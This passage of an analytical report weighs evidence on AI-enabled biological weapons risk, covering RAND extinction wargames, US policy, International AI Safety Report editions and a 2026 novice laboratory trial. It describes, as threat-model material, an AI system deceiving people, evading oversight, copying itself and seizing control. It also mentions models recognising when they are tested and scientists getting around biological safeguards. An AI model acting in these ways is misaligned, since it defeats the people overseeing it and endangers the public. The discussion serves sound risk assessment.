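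In the pathogen scenario, an AI system would have to carry out every stage of a biological attack and start a pandemic. It would then have to find the isolated groups that survived and kill them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers on what this would require. In all three scenarios, the system would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
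- control over important physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The last of these is difficult because AI depends on power stations and data centres, which would almost certainly shut down once enough of the people who run them had died. The system would then still have to reach the survivors, and without human helpers it would need robots that could do a wide range of physical work.

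The researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article went somewhat further, calling the threat plausible. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons alone. It considered extreme climate heating a true extinction threat, though AI's contribution was unclear. In all three scenarios, extinction was implausible unless someone or something deliberately pursued it.

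Even if the study's three researchers had found no conclusive route to extinction, that would not have shown that the probability of extinction was low. They were also sceptical of existing forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, and they did not offer their own.

Critics mainly object that the researchers assessed how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, when an AI system might first take control. Conquerors have usually had to kill only a small part of a country's population before the rest surrendered. An AI system that had gained lasting control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Critics add that a system much more capable than people might use methods other than the three that people had thought of.

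This is a serious objection to using the study as general reassurance about AI. If people had already lost control, the isolated communities that the researchers saw as a major obstacle would offer much less protection. But the objection assumes that an AI system can take control, which is the step that most needs evidence. It also has little bearing on a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. The RAND study's extinction scenario is a loss of control with disease as the weapon, so the study's findings do not apply directly to the misuse that Homeland Security had examined.

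### Private studies that can look official

In August 2026, RAND published a report with nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks. RAND does a great deal of work for the government, but its researchers' conclusions are not federal positions. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised the danger described in the report as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable" if government, scientists, health officials and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

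*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about how the government might respond to a biological threat involving advanced AI. Its proposals include better disease surveillance and early warning. Such exercises can expose gaps in the government's plans, but they assume the threat, so they provide no evidence of how likely an attack is.

Some private researchers are more worried than the official bodies were. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites recent assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, support their doubts about the importance of tacit knowledge with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out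 complex chemical work to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do more than experts expect, although chemistry is an imperfect guide to work with living organisms. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is also a private body, despite its name, and is easy to confuse with the commission that Congress created.

### Federal policy up to December 2026

In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. He also directed the Department of Energy to set up a pilot project for classified testing, according to the National Academies.

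Trump's administration continued to treat biological misuse of AI as a risk after revoking Biden's order. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens, and that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks in the near future. It assigned the evaluation of frontier models for such risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It also called for an enforced rule that federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The plan did not estimate how likely an attack was or how many people one might kill.

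*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in November 2026, describes two policies from that year that put some of this into practice. In July the White House issued a policy to stop high-risk life-science research, including experiments that would make pathogens more dangerous. The policy covers plans to create such a pathogen from a computer-generated design, but it does not prohibit purely computational work, such as developing the software that produces designs, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

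On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and the sequences they order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the standards, and it has warned that existing screening tools might fail to detect some new sequences designed with AI. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers.

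Both policies apply mainly when a design is turned into physical material, the step where the National Academies' committee saw one of the strongest remaining barriers. But as under Biden's order, the screening condition does not cover privately funded buyers, and Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI or its use in biology.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, is undecided about how large the danger is. It notes that AI can increase a person's biological knowledge or skills, but that AI-generated designs may not work and may pose no risk. It cites a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic said that "working scientists" had got around its biological safeguards, though Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the subject. One of them, S. 4363, could require the next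 federal biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology.

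## The International AI Safety Report and other assessments, 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that countries backed at Bletchley, has assessed biological weapons in every edition, and its findings have become less reassuring over time. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so a short update on capabilities and risks was published in October 2025 and a second update, on safeguards and risk management, that November.

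### How the experts work

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and more than 100 to the second. A smaller team writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a later draft goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, AI companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to use and recommend no specific policies.

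The British government started the process and, according to Bengio, agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. Staff at its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, run the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The government nominees give only technical feedback, so a government with a nominee on the panel has not endorsed the findings. The 2025 panel included a US Commerce Department official. The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries includes China, as the 2025 list did, but not the United States, though the list may be incomplete.

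Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models, partly to complement the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and other broader reviews. They dropped bias, privacy and copyright but kept biological weapons.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, and they also produce much of the evidence on biology. An asterisk marks company research, and in the October 2025 update, all five sources on how AI might help with a biological weapon have one. Companies could have reasons to play down their products' dangers or to advertise their capabilities, so it is hard to say which way this might bias the evidence.

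### How the judgement changed

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* concluded that general-purpose AI did not present "a clear current threat" in biology. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that it helped malicious people obtain pathogens. The report added that future threats were hard to rule out.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report included results from o1, a new OpenAI model. Expert judges preferred o1's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with PhDs 72% of the time, and o1 supplied some details that the judges could not find online. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". A plan that experts prefer on paper may still fail in a laboratory, and OpenAI had not tested whether the model was useful to novices. The report called the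 real-world impact unclear, but said it was becoming harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future.

That edition was already slightly out of date when it appeared. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, a considerably stronger model. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were completed.

In October 2025, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) expressed more concern, stating that AI systems "could soon assist" users in developing biological weapons. It called the evidence "limited and contested", because many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. The February 2026 edition reported that leading models matched or exceeded experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that substantial uncertainty remained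 about what this meant for actual attacks.

### What the 2026 edition relies on

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a virology troubleshooting test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with photographs and microscope images. An industry group supported the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts who took the test. This figure is a ranking, so it does not show how many questions o3 answered correctly. The questions also came from specialists, who know which details matter. A beginner might not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong.

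Uplift studies assess the risk more directly because they measure what people achieve with AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies found either no effect or a small one that was usually not statistically significant. But the groups were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and the models soon became outdated. In a newer study by Anthropic, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. This is the strongest evidence of uplift in the report's 2026 edition, but it comes from a company testing its own models on proxy tasks. Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies to confirm it.

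For AI-enabled biological tools, the International AI Safety Report relied mainly on two surveys. In one, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the top tools therefore had a high misuse rating and could be downloaded by anyone. The rating already takes accessibility into account, however, so the large open-source share should not be counted as an additional risk. The other survey found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11, though many of the rest may be harmless enough not to need any.

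In 2025, researchers used AI to design a virus that infects bacteria, the first time anyone had used generative AI to design a whole genome. The experiment shows that AI can design a complete working virus in at least one case. But the model did not have to predict how a virus would spread between people or cause disease in them, and the National Academies' committee had found that data on those traits were scarce.

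These results cannot be converted directly into the probability of an attack. Researchers usually test one AI system at a time, although an attacker could combine several, and written tests leave out the material barriers to an attack. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the available tests overestimated or underestimated the risk.

### Why developers added safeguards without proof

In 2025, three companies released models with extra safeguards, although none had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, though it lacked what it called "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to trigger an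 early warning.

The safeguards include filters on users' requests and models' answers. An unnecessary filter will block some legitimate scientists' requests, but if a company omits a filter and its model is dangerous, someone may use the model in an attack before the company discovers the danger. It can therefore make sense to add a filter even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

The companies' decisions are therefore weak evidence about what the models could do. They show that the tests were no longer reassuring enough, not that a novice with one of these models could succeed. The companies also chose their own thresholds, so another developer could have tested the same model and decided differently.

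The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If officials act early, they may adopt rules that do not work or that obstruct medical research, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, a dangerous capability may already be widely available. Open-weight models are particularly difficult because their developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

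### Deaths, catastrophe and extinction

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report treat biological weapons as a serious risk without estimating how many people such a weapon might kill. The table compares their statements on severity.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a biological attack | No estimate in the biology chapter | No estimate in the biology chapter |
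| Catastrophe in the biology chapter | One passing reference, without a definition | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with natural disease | Some experts think engineered diseases could be far worse | Some models can design pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents |
| Extinction in the biology chapter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Extinction in the loss-of-control chapter | Some experts consider it possible | Some experts consider it plausible, others implausible |
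| Glossary entries for catastrophe or extinction | None | None |

In 2025, the International AI Safety Report mentioned catastrophe only in passing. It noted that biological weapons had become central to discussions of the "potential catastrophic impacts of advanced AI", but it did not set a threshold for catastrophe or describe a particular event. The term could therefore cover very different outcomes, since a disease worse than any natural one could still fall far short of causing extinction.

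Both editions of the International AI Safety Report discuss extinction under loss of control. Some experts think losing control of AI could lead to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that people will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. The report's consensus was that current systems could not cause such a loss of control.

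In 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed abilities that might allow an AI system to escape control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself. None of these abilities is specific to biology. The biology chapters are mainly about people misusing AI and do not include an assessment of whether an attack could kill everyone.

### The trial that the writers were waiting for

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund a large laboratory trial whose results came out on 18 February 2026, after the 2026 edition had gone to press. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier trials of hands-on work were rare, and were usually short or had ten or fewer participants.

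The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

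Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

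The trial found some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks before failing. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

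Active Site's own summary of its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair if "large" means a fivefold or tenfold uplift, but the trial cannot exclude a doubling. The industry group and its co-funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But they had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started work.

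### Whether the evidence overstates the danger or lags behind it

People who think the official evidence overstates the danger can point to the gap between how well models do on tests and how much they help in the laboratory. Models that outperformed virologists on written questions did not noticeably help beginners complete the core sequence. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how many beginners would succeed and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique is often easier than reading about it. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

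The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some tasks. Participants did the steps separately and did not have to complete a whole project. A real novice would probably find the work harder.

But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and might learn to use AI better than these volunteers. They had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, more practice with AI might not have helped, since the heaviest users did no better than the others at growing cells.

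The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. AI made no clear difference in one long virology exercise for which both groups received the main scientific paper on the subject. The researchers suspect that having the paper let participants interpret a single article instead of searching the literature.

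The other criticism is that official assessments lag behind the technology. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the laboratory trial relied mainly on models available that June, which were about a year and a half old by December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, and that models with tools such as web search could increasingly automate parts of sensitive laboratory work. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

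The trial did not cover general-purpose agents that operate specialised biological tools. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that such combinations might have capabilities that developers miss when they test each system alone. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the existing studies, but the group did not measure the possible danger it described.

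The trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that beginners can do the work. It is much weaker evidence about how much later models could help beginners, and it provides almost no evidence about trained scientists. Researchers would have to repeat such trials with newer models and more experienced people to find out.

Even if a future trial found a large uplift, the danger might not increase by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They were judging a hypothetical result, and an outbreak can be far smaller than a pandemic.
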